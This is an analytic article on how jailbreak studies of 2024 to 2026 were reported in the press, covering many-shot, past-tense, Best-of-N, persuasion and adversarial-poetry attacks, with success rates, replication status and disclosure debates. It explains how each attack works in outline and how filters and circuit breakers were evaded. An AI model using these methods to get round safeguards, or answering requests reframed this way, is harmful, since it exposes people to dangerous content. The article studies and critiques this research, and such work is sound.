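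Both studies used different models from the original, and the first also used different requests, so neither shows whether the original 52 percent was right. By 2026, fixed disguises seem to have become much less effective against the best-defended models, though the evidence about ASCII art itself is only indirect. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured success rates near zero for a family of attacks that alter a request in preset ways, and higher rates for attacks that adjust to the model's replies.

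### What Anthropic found about long prompts

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then adds the real request. It became practical because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had grown from the length of a long essay to that of several novels in about a year.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack failed completely with a handful of examples and worked consistently with hundreds. The increase was regular enough to predict. They measured what one might call a model's reluctance, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a harmful answer. It follows a power law:

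reluctance = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level of reluctance, α sets how fast the reluctance falls as examples are added, and K is a floor, which may be zero. If K is zero, each doubling of the examples cuts the reluctance by the same fraction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the reluctance starts at 4, which means a probability of about 2 percent. Quadrupling the number of examples would halve the reluctance to 2 and raise the probability to about 14 percent.

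The same kind of curve describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt. This makes the attack hard to fix, because a defense that stops a model from learning harmful behavior from examples might also make it worse at learning harmless tasks. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, and the attack needed fewer examples to work on them.

Ordinary refusal training and training aimed at this specific attack both raised C but left α about the same. An attacker would need a longer prompt, but a long enough one would still work. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough protection for a product with a limited context window. They doubt it would last, because adding another jailbreak to the examples shortened the required prompt again.

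The researchers tested harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and disinformation, on Claude 2.0. To compare companies, they asked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy. All five models adopted the bad answers. This shows that the weakness was general, but agreeing with a nasty statement is very different from explaining how to build a weapon. The researchers could not include Google's models, which did not provide the probabilities the test required.

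A program that detects refusals scored the responses to harmful requests, so the published percentages do not measure how useful Claude 2.0's answers were. The basic attack required API access, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

### From 61 percent to 2 percent

Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which accompanied the paper, reports that one defense cut the attack's success rate "in one case" from 61 to 2 percent. That case covered only deception requests to Claude 2.0. Another defense, which put examples of refusals before the user's prompt, only lowered the rate to 54 percent.

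The blog post describes the successful method as one of several that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it. The paper says more simply that the system adds warning text before and after the prompt. A model that treated every long document as a possible attack would also resist many-shot jailbreaking, but few customers would want it. Anil and colleagues say that the warnings still had to be tested to see how much they would interfere with ordinary use.

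Anthropic also wrote in the post that models at the time did not "yet pose truly catastrophic risks". The experiments did not test this claim. Anthropic gave it as one reason why publishing was safe, and added that future models might be more dangerous.

### Which facts reached readers

TechCrunch and The Guardian covered the announcement within a day. News Minimalist's *AI safety features can be bypassed with harmful examples* (2024) dates the Guardian story to the afternoon of April 3. The story ran in print the next day as *AI Tools Easily Tricked Into Safety Breaches, Say Researchers* (Hern, 2024). Hern opened by writing that users could bypass the safety features on some of the most powerful AI tools "simply by flooding them with examples of wrongdoing". News Minimalist's summary of the story mentions mandatory warnings as a possible fix that might reduce performance. If the summary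 is accurate, the Guardian story described the defense better than Anthropic's blog post did.

Four other stories reported the details unevenly. SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic researchers detail how ‘many-shot jailbreaking’ can manipulate AI responses* (2024) on April 2. The other three are The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures*, Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier* and ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models*.

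| Story | Models tested | Fall from 61% to 2% | Advance notice to other developers | No catastrophic risk yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE | Not named | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | Not named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live Science | Claude 2 only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ITPro | All five | No | Yes | No |

None of the four described the power law beyond saying that more examples help the attacker. None said the paper was unreviewed, and none quoted an outside researcher, whereas The New York Times had quoted two in July 2023.

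The coverage seems to have depended largely on which document the reporter used. The Decoder and Live Science followed the blog post closely and repeated its most reassuring number. ITPro quoted the paper at length, so it listed the right models and passed on the warning that a complete fix might be impossible, but it left out the defense that had worked. Its headline also combined two separate results by linking instructions for weapons and explosives to "Claude, Llama, and GPT", although the cross-company test had not involved weapons.

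Live Science's article had the most facts but also the most misleading headline, because Anil and colleagues did not report a test of Claude 3 Opus and the basic attack did not work through the ChatGPT app. The article also wrongly listed Google's Gemini among the affected systems, and OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same error by naming Google DeepMind's models. Anil and colleagues' abstract mentions Google only as one of the companies that had lengthened their context windows. SiliconANGLE incorrectly reported that retraining models to reject the attack had shown promise, but the blog post says that retraining "merely delayed the jailbreak".

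### Conference acceptance, but no sign of arXiv

Anthropic released the many-shot paper before peer review but apparently never posted it on arXiv. No arXiv entry has turned up. One of the researchers, Schaeffer (2024), lists the venue as "Arxiv 2024" on the page *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, perhaps just out of habit, but links to Anthropic's website. Live Science found the PDF on sanity.io, a hosting service.

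Anil and colleagues later published the paper, after peer review, in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, about eight months after the announcement. The paper already included a partial check, in which a separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with new code and a public benchmark. They found it more successful than the other jailbreaks in that benchmark. The researchers fairly call this an unofficial replication, since it came from the same project.

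Later evidence supports Anthropic's claim that existing training could handle the short version of the attack, which uses only a few examples. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, a short in-context attack scored lowest of 11 methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two versions of GPT-4o. That result doesn't show how the same models would handle hundreds of examples, which was the new part of Anthropic's finding.

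| Entry | ArtPrompt | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Date posted | February 19, 2024 | April 2, 2024 |
| First coverage | Tom's Hardware, by March 7, 2024 | SiliconANGLE and TechCrunch, April 2, 2024 |
| Release route | Probably found on a server | Company announcement |
| Headline claim | Ars Technica: ASCII art elicits harmful responses from five major chatbots | The Guardian: researchers say AI tools are easily tricked into safety breaches |
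| Review status in the story | No mention in Tom's Hardware | No mention in the four stories compared above |
| Conditions left out | Success rates from 20 to 78 percent, many tries per request | Harmful requests tested on Claude 2.0, access through a programming interface |
| Review outcome | ACL, August 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Later test | None known on the same five models; ASCII art still worked on some newer ones | None known of the long version on the same models |
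| Verdict | Untested | Untested |

Releasing the research through the company brought coverage weeks sooner and gave reporters a plain-language summary, a reason to care and a hopeful ending. It also let Anthropic choose which of its results to present first. Readers of the ArtPrompt stories had no such guide, and the coverage was mostly about how funny the method was. The wait for a story did not lead to more checking in either case. Tom's Hardware had 17 days and printed less about the evidence than Live Science did.

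### The case for publishing before review

Anthropic's main argument for publishing was that many-shot jailbreaking was hard to fix, and that more researchers working on it might find a solution sooner. It had already briefed other developers in confidence, and said it wanted a culture in which companies share such discoveries. It also thought others would soon find the attack, if they hadn't already, because it was simple and short versions had been published. A Slashdot commenter similarly claimed to have used the ASCII art attack for over a year, which is plausible but can't be verified.

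Waiting for peer review would have delayed coverage of ArtPrompt by about six months and of many-shot jailbreaking by about eight. Yang and colleagues waited eleven months for a journal to accept their follow-up.

The private briefing complicates Anthropic's argument, though, because a confidential message can warn the companies that can patch their models without telling anyone else. Going public has to add something to that, and it does reach academics, smaller developers and people who run open models, none of whom would be on a private list. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, did not mention telling the companies first in their ethics statement. They acknowledged that attackers could misuse the work and promised to release code and prompts to help other testers.

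### The case against, and the replies

One objection is that the public gets numbers nobody has checked. Nguyen and colleagues got a success rate of 100 percent with the word search, and 50 percent with their stricter judge, just by sampling 100 answers to each unchanged request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that language models used as automated judges tended to label safe answers unsafe.

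Peer review might not have helped much. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional review is too slow and too coarse to catch results that others cannot reproduce. The team rebuilt 30 published attacks, not including these two, and on average their success rates came within a third of a percentage point of the originals, though individual results differed by as much as 20 points. The average may make the original papers look more accurate than they were, because the team made an extra round of repairs only when its own version scored much too low. And since the team generally kept each paper's own definition of success, a match confirms the number but doesn't show that the answers were dangerous. Still, the figures in jailbreak papers appear to be mostly real. The problem with the early 2024 stories was that they left out conditions a reporter could have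 found in the preprints.

Another worry is that publishing a jailbreak advertises it. The Slashdot commenter who claimed to know the ASCII trick wanted researchers to "quit blowing up methods". This worry is more serious now than it was in 2024, because Fang and colleagues' AI agents took an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack, and for eight of the 30 papers they had no usable code to start from. Keeping the code private is weak protection if the text fully describes the method. Peer review doesn't help either, since an attack in conference proceedings is as public as one on arXiv.

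Maple and colleagues publish the overall results of their benchmark, which comes from an industry consortium, but withhold the prompts, code and detailed settings. They also consult companies before release. Approved auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence, but everyone else has to trust the people with access. This approach suits a benchmark of known attacks better than a paper whose purpose is to present a new attack.

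An announcement like Anthropic's is also publicity for the company. It presents the firm as both the discoverer of a danger and a responsible guardian against it, with its own staff as the only source. SiliconANGLE, suspicious for a different reason, asked what harm there was in a chatbot explaining how to pick a lock when the information is easy to find. It also complained that a company with billions in backing seemed more worried about censoring answers than about their quality. Anthropic's best defense is that it published unflattering results. The attack was demonstrated mainly on its own model, and the paper says plainly that more refusal training would not solve the problem.

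Anil and colleagues claimed only that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweighed the risk. One reason they gave was that few people were yet using language models in high-stakes work such as defense and health care, which they expected to change quickly. By their reasoning, as models become more capable and more widely used, there is less reason to publish a new attack in full and more reason to tell developers about it quickly.

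## July to December 2024: past-tense requests and Best-of-N

In the second half of 2024, two preprints reported almost the same success rate against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. The past-tense preprint reported harmful answers to 88 percent of its test requests with up to 20 tries per request, and the Best-of-N preprint reported 89 percent with up to 10,000. Both counted a request as a success if any try worked, so a headline that gives only the percentage makes two very different results look alike.

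### One success in many tries

If every try has the same chance p of success, and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single try fails, and (1 − p)^K is the chance that all K tries fail. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1 percent of the time, which has about a 60 percent chance of working at least once in 90 tries. An attack that works only 0.01 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 10,000 tries. In both cases, the chance of success on each try stays the same.

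The formula can also convert a headline success rate into a chance of success per try. A rate of 88 percent after 20 tries implies about 10 percent per try. A rate of 89 percent after 10,000 tries implies about 0.02 percent, or one success in 4,500 tries. Neither figure matches the rates the researchers measured after only a few tries, because real attacks don't follow the formula.

The main reason is that some requests are much harder to break than others. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 10 percent chance per try and the other half 0.01 percent. The average is about 5 percent, for which the formula would give a 99 percent success rate after 90 tries. But by then the attack would have broken nearly all the easy requests and hardly any of the hard ones, so the actual rate would be about 50 percent. Success rates in such a test climb quickly at first and then slowly.

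Tries can also affect one another, since some attacks adjust to each refusal. Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking the best of many answers can multiply the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly passes one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly pass at least one if it grades 10,000 of them, so an attack that never worked could score close to 100 percent.

### What the past-tense paper measured

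Andriushchenko and Flammarion, of the Swiss university EPFL, posted their paper on July 16, 2024. Their attack rewords a harmful request as a question about the past. They took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and tried 20 rewordings of each. They scored the answers with three judges: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B instructed to require specific details, and a list of refusal phrases.

| Target model | Asked directly, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama 3 judge | Past tense, phrase list |
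|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% |

The abstract leads with the rise from 1 to 88 percent on GPT-4o, where 88 percent is the highest rate under any of the three judges. The comparison also changes both the wording and the number of tries, because the researchers apparently made each direct request once but tried 20 rewordings. With a single rewording, the rate on GPT-4o was 57 percent, so most of the rise came from the wording, and the extra tries added the last 31 points.

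The success rate often began to level off after about ten tries, so some requests must have failed in nearly every rewording. If every request had had a 57 percent chance per try, five tries would have worked on about 98 percent of them and 20 on practically all. The attack did best on subjects such as hacking and fraud, and on requests that called for general knowledge. It did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain telltale words that a model can detect in any tense.

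The past tense itself seems to matter, though it isn't the whole explanation. Rewording the requests in the future tense reached 61 percent on GPT-4o but only 5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that refusal training may include more examples about future or hypothetical acts, or that models may treat historical questions as less harmful.

"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" also tested attack strings of the kind that made news in July 2023. According to the Llama 3 judge, strings developed on Vicuna worked on 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 percent of those to GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model. GPT-4o was far more vulnerable to the much simpler method of rewording requests in the past tense.

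### Six models, then eight, then ten

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added target models to the paper after reporters first wrote about it. The Decoder counted six in *Researchers uncover an all-too-easy trick to bypass LLM safeguards*, while a later July version of the paper lists eight. The two additions were probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, since the researchers dated their references for both to July 19, three days after they posted the paper. By April 2025 they had also added two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The figures of 1 and 88 percent for GPT-4o did not change.

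The 84 and 78 percent figures for the o1 models are hard to interpret on their own. OpenAI had trained these models to reason about its safety rules, and they often recognized in their reasoning summaries that a past-tense request might be harmful. They frequently answered anyway because the question was historical. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found many of the answers less useful to an attacker. Some explained how to write an article instead of supplying the harmful article itself. They concluded that reasoning had made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common, and called for finer measures of usefulness.

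OpenAI had also put a filter in front of the o1 models, even for researchers using the API. It blocked 78 percent of direct requests on average but only 27 percent of past-tense ones. The team had not designed the attack to get past a filter.

### Which stories mentioned the 20 tries

The Decoder gave the 88 percent figure with the 20 attempts, as did DailyAI's *LLM refusal training easily bypassed with past tense prompts* (2024), published on July 22, which quoted the relevant sentence from the abstract. Both articles described the researchers' proposed fix. Neither mentioned that the paper was unreviewed or gave the other two judges' lower figures in its text.

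Both reporters tried the attack on GPT-4o and got an answer, and DailyAI added that OpenAI had not yet patched the weakness. Their success is unsurprising for an attack that works more than half the time on the first try.

The Decoder also reported success rates of 100 percent for hacking and fraud. JailbreakBench has only ten requests in each category, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent.

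Pedamallu (2024), in *A Simple Trick To Jailbreak LLMs like ChatGPT*, told readers of FavTutor, a programming-help site, that "even a common person can do it easily". Given the 57 percent rate, that is a fair description of GPT-4o, but not of Llama 3 8B. DAIR.AI Academy's research digest summarizes Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper but omits the number of tries behind the rise from 1 to 88 percent, and its garbled wording makes direct requests seem to produce both figures.

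### The fix and the 2026 reproduction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that further training could remove the weakness, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with past-tense requests and refusals. When refusals made up 2 percent of the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74 to 24 percent, and at 5 percent it fell to zero. The share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model wrongly refused rose from 3 percent to 6 percent with the first mixture and 22 percent with the second. The researchers thought that more training data could improve this trade-off. They also suggested screening a model's answers, since a developer cannot foresee every way of wording a question.

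A later test came close to reproducing the 88 percent figure. Fang and colleagues, whose AI agents rebuilt 30 published attacks in 2026, got 83.9 percent on GPT-4o with settings matched to the original. The 4.1-point gap is small for a test of this size, because 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 80 and 93 percent.

The agents' first version fell more than ten points short, so it went through the team's extra round of repairs, which may make the agreement look closer than it is. The 83.9 percent can't be a simple count out of 100 requests, so the team must have tested a different number or averaged several runs. Still, the reproduction supports the July 2024 headlines about GPT-4o, and the verdict on the claim for that model is "stood". The stories that gave a percentage also gave the number of tries, and even the single-try rate would justify "easily bypassed".

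### 10,000 tries, and what they cost

Hughes, Price and colleagues posted *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on December 4, 2024. Their attack relies much more on repetition, resending each request with small random changes until an answer counts as harmful. They tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark.

GPT-4o judged the answers first, and people then reviewed every answer it had flagged. This review was important because 10,000 tries could produce many false successes. An answer passed if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete, although the researchers describe most of the successes as comprehensive. The procedure may also have missed some successes, because a wrongly flagged answer could end the search on a request, which then counted as a failure when a person rejected the answer.

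| Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% ($4) | 34% ($7) | 8% ($17) |
| 100 | 49% ($9) | 41% ($14) | 11% ($34) |
| 1,000 | 74% ($87) | 63% ($135) | 30% ($343) |
| 10,000 | 89% ($866) | 78% ($1,352) | 50% ($3,428) |

The team tested Gemini without Google's optional safety filter. They estimated the figures for smaller budgets by reshuffling the results of the long runs.

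More than half of the successes on GPT-4o came within the first 100 tries. With the 0.02 percent chance per try that the formula implies for every request, 50 tries would have succeeded on only about 1 percent of requests, instead of 42 percent. The requests evidently ranged from very easy to very hard. Their order of difficulty was similar across models, so difficulty seems to depend partly on the request itself.

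The dollar figures appear to cover all 159 requests, including the cost of running the judge. If so, an attacker would have paid about $6 for each request that GPT-4o eventually answered. The $9 figure for 100 tries is probably too low because the team's cost figures rise in proportion to the number of tries. Early tries should cost more in total than later ones, since the attack is still attempting nearly every request.

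Repetition alone did not explain the results. When the team sent each request unchanged 500 times, success rates for the strongest model from each company were 3.5 to 22 times lower than with random changes. This comparison is fairer than the one in the past-tense abstract because both methods got the same number of tries.

The rise was regular enough to forecast. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, a relative of the curve in Anthropic's many-shot paper:

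−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of tries, a sets the starting level and b sets how fast the success rate approaches 100 percent. The researchers used only the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rates at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. They wrote that the attack "may eventually jailbreak any target request" but that larger tests would have to confirm it. The paper included no such test, and the curve may not hold beyond 10,000 tries.

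When the team resent a wording that had worked, it produced a harmful answer only 46 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 percent on GPT-4o. The team concluded that the attack mostly exploits randomness in how models respond, and found no pattern that distinguished the successful changes from the others.

### "89 percent of the time"

Anthropic promoted the Best-of-N paper on December 13, nine days after its release. The company's part in the work was smaller than the coverage suggests. Three of the ten authors worked there, but the three lead researchers came from elsewhere and received computing credits and funding from Anthropic. The team warned other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, before announcing the results.

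Press coverage took another week to appear. 404 Media's *APpaREnTLy THiS iS hoW yoU JaIlBreAk AI* introduced the research as Anthropic's and made the essential point about repetition in its first lines, describing an algorithm that "keeps tweaking prompts until it gets a harmful response". The aggregator Best of AI dates the story December 21, and its summary includes both the 10,000 attempts and a success rate above 50 percent on all the models.

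Other outlets picked up the story from 404 Media and left out some of these details. Landymore wrote in Futurism's *Stupidly Easy Hack Can Jailbreak Even the Most Advanced AI Chatbots* that the method fooled its targets "52 percent of the time after 10,000 attacks". The preprint gives 52 percent as the lowest rate among the models, not the overall rate, and its cost table lists a slightly lower rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Landymore also wrote that the method worked on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89 and 78 percent "of the time", and called them some of the worst offenders. The rates for Claude 3 Opus (92 percent) and GPT-4o mini (95 percent) were higher.

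The phrase "of the time" is the more serious problem. A reader would assume that nearly nine in ten messages with odd typing get a harmful answer from GPT-4o. The 89 percent is the share of requests that worked at least once, and each could have failed thousands of times first. Landymore mentioned the 10,000 attacks one paragraph earlier, so a careful reader could have worked this out. The researchers were partly to blame, since they had announced that the attack worked on Claude 3 Opus 92 percent of the time.

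Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Can Be Jailbroken to Answer Any Question* gave no success rates or number of tries, but it did explain that the algorithm keeps changing a prompt until the chatbot answers. "Any question" overstates the results, because the attack never succeeded on 11 percent of the requests with GPT-4o and half of them with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The article also said that Anthropic had published the research "today", though the preprint had appeared more than two weeks earlier. It described the audio experiments as training a voice generator on a real person's voice, when the team had spoken harmful requests to models that accept sound.

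Neither Landymore nor Gizmodo told readers that the paper was unreviewed. For this paper, however, the missing number of tries probably misled them more.

### A year to peer review

Hughes and colleagues posted a revised version of "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" on December 19, 2024, and published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, about a year after the first version and the first headlines. The abstract still gives success rates of 89 and 78 percent with 10,000 samples, and adds that the attack also worked on reasoning models such as o1.

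The 2024 preprint contained errors that a careful reviewer might catch. For instance, the text reverses the cost table's approximate rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 500 tries. It also gives two success rates, 67 and 86 percent, for the same test of a defended model called Cygnet. These errors do not affect the two headline figures.

No one is known to have repeated the full 10,000-try test on the same versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The verdict on the Best-of-N headline is therefore "untested", even though the paper passed peer review and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

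| Entry | Past tense | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Date posted | July 16, 2024 | December 4, 2024 |
| First coverage | DailyAI, July 22, 2024, the earliest dated story known; The Decoder was probably earlier | 404 Media, by December 21, 2024 |
| Release route | Probably found on a server | Promotion by Anthropic |
| Headline claim | DailyAI: past-tense prompts easily bypass refusal training | Gizmodo: chatbots can be jailbroken to answer any question |
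| Review status in the story | No mention in The Decoder or DailyAI | No mention in Futurism or Gizmodo |
| Conditions left out | Lower rates from other judges | Up to 10,000 tries; many requests never worked |
| Review outcome | NeurIPS workshop, December 2024; ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Later test | 83.9 percent on GPT-4o in 2026, against 88.0 percent reported | None known on the same models |
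| Verdict | Stood, for GPT-4o | Untested |

### How stronger safeguards fared

Hughes and colleagues also attacked models with extra protection, including one trained with circuit breakers, which interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack succeeded on 52 percent of requests to this model, compared with 94 percent on a similar model without the defense.

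Cygnet, from the security company Gray Swan, combined circuit breakers with other, undisclosed defenses. The standard attack succeeded on 5 percent of requests. After the researchers tailored the model's instructions to the attack, the rate rose to 67 percent, or 86 percent by the other figure. Cygnet cut off about 90 percent of the answers that the judge flagged as harmful, but often after some harmful information had appeared. A system that checks the whole answer before showing it would not have this weakness.

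The reasoning models resisted the attack somewhat better than their predecessors. The team got a 69 percent success rate on o1-mini after 3,000 tries, compared with 85 percent on GPT-4o mini after 1,000.

A model with a low attack success rate over a few tries may still be unsafe against many. Feng (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that risk grows faster in some models than in others as the number of tries increases. Some models that looked robust in standard tests were much less robust when attackers could make many tries in parallel. Two models with the same score on one try could therefore rank very differently after 1,000.

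### Persistent attackers and ordinary users

Developers have good reason to worry about the figure for large numbers of tries, because software can send thousands of variations and an attacker needs only one useful answer. A safeguard that misses one harmful try in 10,000 would still let about 100 through in a million. Combining Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking also cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74 percent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of 28.

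However, the success rate doesn't reflect the difficulties an attacker would face. The attacker has to find the one useful answer among thousands of refusals and failures. Hughes and colleagues had an automated judge and people to check its work, but someone who needs a chatbot's help with a dangerous subject may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. A company could also notice and suspend an account that sends thousands of versions of the same harmful request.

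Ordinary users see a failure rate far below 89 percent. When the team sent each of the 159 requests once in its normal wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to only one, or 0.6 percent. Most people never send such requests, and for those who do, a few random typos would not usually change the result.

The July and December papers reported nearly the same success rate against GPT-4o, but the past-tense attack in the July paper is closer to everyday use. It needs no unusual typing and worked on GPT-4o more than half the time on the first try. A casual user could even use it by accident when asking a question about history, whereas the December attack mainly helps people with software and patience.

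## 2025 and 2026: persuasion, poetry and "drunk" models

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 made the news with jailbreaks that were easy to picture, which used flattery, poetry or simulated drunkenness. None needed the thousands of automated attempts used in Best-of-N. The headlines mostly left out how mild some of the requests were and how much access to the model some of the methods required.

### Persuading a chatbot

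On July 18, 2025, researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, released the preprint *Call Me A Jerk*. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested whether tactics that work on people, such as citing an authority, also get a chatbot to comply with requests it tends to refuse. The seven tactics came from a book on influence by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers.

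The requests were mild. The user asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either for an insult or for a way to make lidocaine, a common local anesthetic. Over 28,000 conversations, the model complied 72.0 percent of the time when the message used a persuasion tactic and 33.3 percent when a similar message did not. For one tactic, the comparison message got an insult in 90 percent of conversations, so there was little room for persuasion to increase compliance.

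Shapiro, a technology executive and one of the researchers, announced the study on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The technology site GeekWire reported that "the same psychology tricks that work on real people" can coax language models past their guardrails. Its article named the model and described both requests.

Ten months later the team published a larger version of the study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), in PNAS, a peer-reviewed journal. They ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, and this time asked for help making six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. The rate rose for every combination of model and tactic, but the average gain of 16 percentage points was less than half the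 39-point gain in the first study. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the newer models, whose reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and to the harder requests.

The researchers picked the six substances after a pilot test, keeping those that the models helped with only some of the time. That is a sensible way to measure a shift in compliance, because a request that never works or always works leaves little room for movement. But it means that both studies tested borderline requests, and neither measured how persuasion affects requests that a model refuses nearly every time. GeekWire's opening left out that condition, so the verdict on its claim is "qualified".

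Wharton's page about the 2025 study now describes it as preliminary and links to the newer figures. The journal version led to a second round of stories. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, Dolan (2026) wrote for PsyPost that malicious users might not need advanced technical skills. The university's news site published *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* on July 28, 2026. That article opened with the Trump administration's order that Anthropic pull its Fable and Mythos models, neither of which the study had tested.

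### Twenty poems and 25 models

The poetry preprint drew more coverage and dealt with much more dangerous requests. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues posted *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* in November 2025. They rewrote harmful requests as poems to see whether models would still refuse them. Most of the team worked at Icaro Lab, a collaboration between Sapienza University of Rome and the organization DexAI.

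The team wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, on subjects such as weapons, hacking and manipulating people. It sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers. The judges counted 62 percent of the 500 answers as harmful.

A second test used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. A language model turned the requests into English verse, and the researchers sent both versions to every target model. The success rate was 8.08 percent in prose and 43.07 percent in verse.

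| Target model | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
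| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The second test is the better evidence, although most headlines used the first. The results for the handwritten poems don't include a success rate for the same requests in plain prose, so nobody can tell how much of the 62 percent was due to the poetry. The caption also calls them the "Top 20" prompts, which may mean that the team wrote more and kept the ones that worked best. If so, the 62 percent figure would overstate how well an ordinary poem works.

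The word "universal" in the paper's title overstates the results, which varied widely by developer. Verse raised the success rate by 62 percentage points on DeepSeek's models, but by only 7 on OpenAI's and 3 on Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose.

### What a score on 20 poems can establish

With only 20 poems, each one is worth five percentage points. Suppose a model has the same chance p of giving a harmful answer to each poem. The chance that it refuses all 20 is

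(1 − p)^20

The chance of 20 refusals in a row falls to 5 percent when p, the true failure rate, is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. A model that refused every poem, as GPT-5 nano did, could therefore fail up to about 14 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20, which is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 86 percent. GPT-5 answered two of the 20, which is compatible with a rate from about 3 to 30 percent.

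The 20 handwritten poems were also not a random sample, and the choice of poems can make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nine of them but fewer than one in ten of the machine-made poems.

GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 answered none, one and two of the handwritten poems, a pattern that could easily be chance. But the order was the same in the larger test of 1,200 requests, at 1.5, 3.7 and 6.1 percent, so within this family the smaller models do seem to have resisted verse better. Bisconti and colleagues go further and write that smaller models "consistently" refuse more often than larger ones from the same developer. But in their own results, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models answered 23 percent of the requests in verse, and the larger one 9 percent.

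### Three judges and a human check

Three open-weight language models judged every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two labeled it unsafe. All three were also among the 25 targets, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse versions of the 1,200 requests. This overlap is not ideal, but it can hardly explain the main result, because DeepSeek's models did even worse on the poems that people had written.

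Five people then checked 600 of the answers, giving 2,100 labels. The researchers describe the agreement between people and judges as strong. They write in the introduction that people rated 5 percent of all outputs, but 600 out of roughly 60,000 is 1 percent.

The definition of a harmful answer matters more. It covered instructions and technical details, but also "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". A willing answer could therefore count as harmful even if it contained nothing useful, which is the problem the Berkeley group found when it read GPT-4's full reply in Scots Gaelic.

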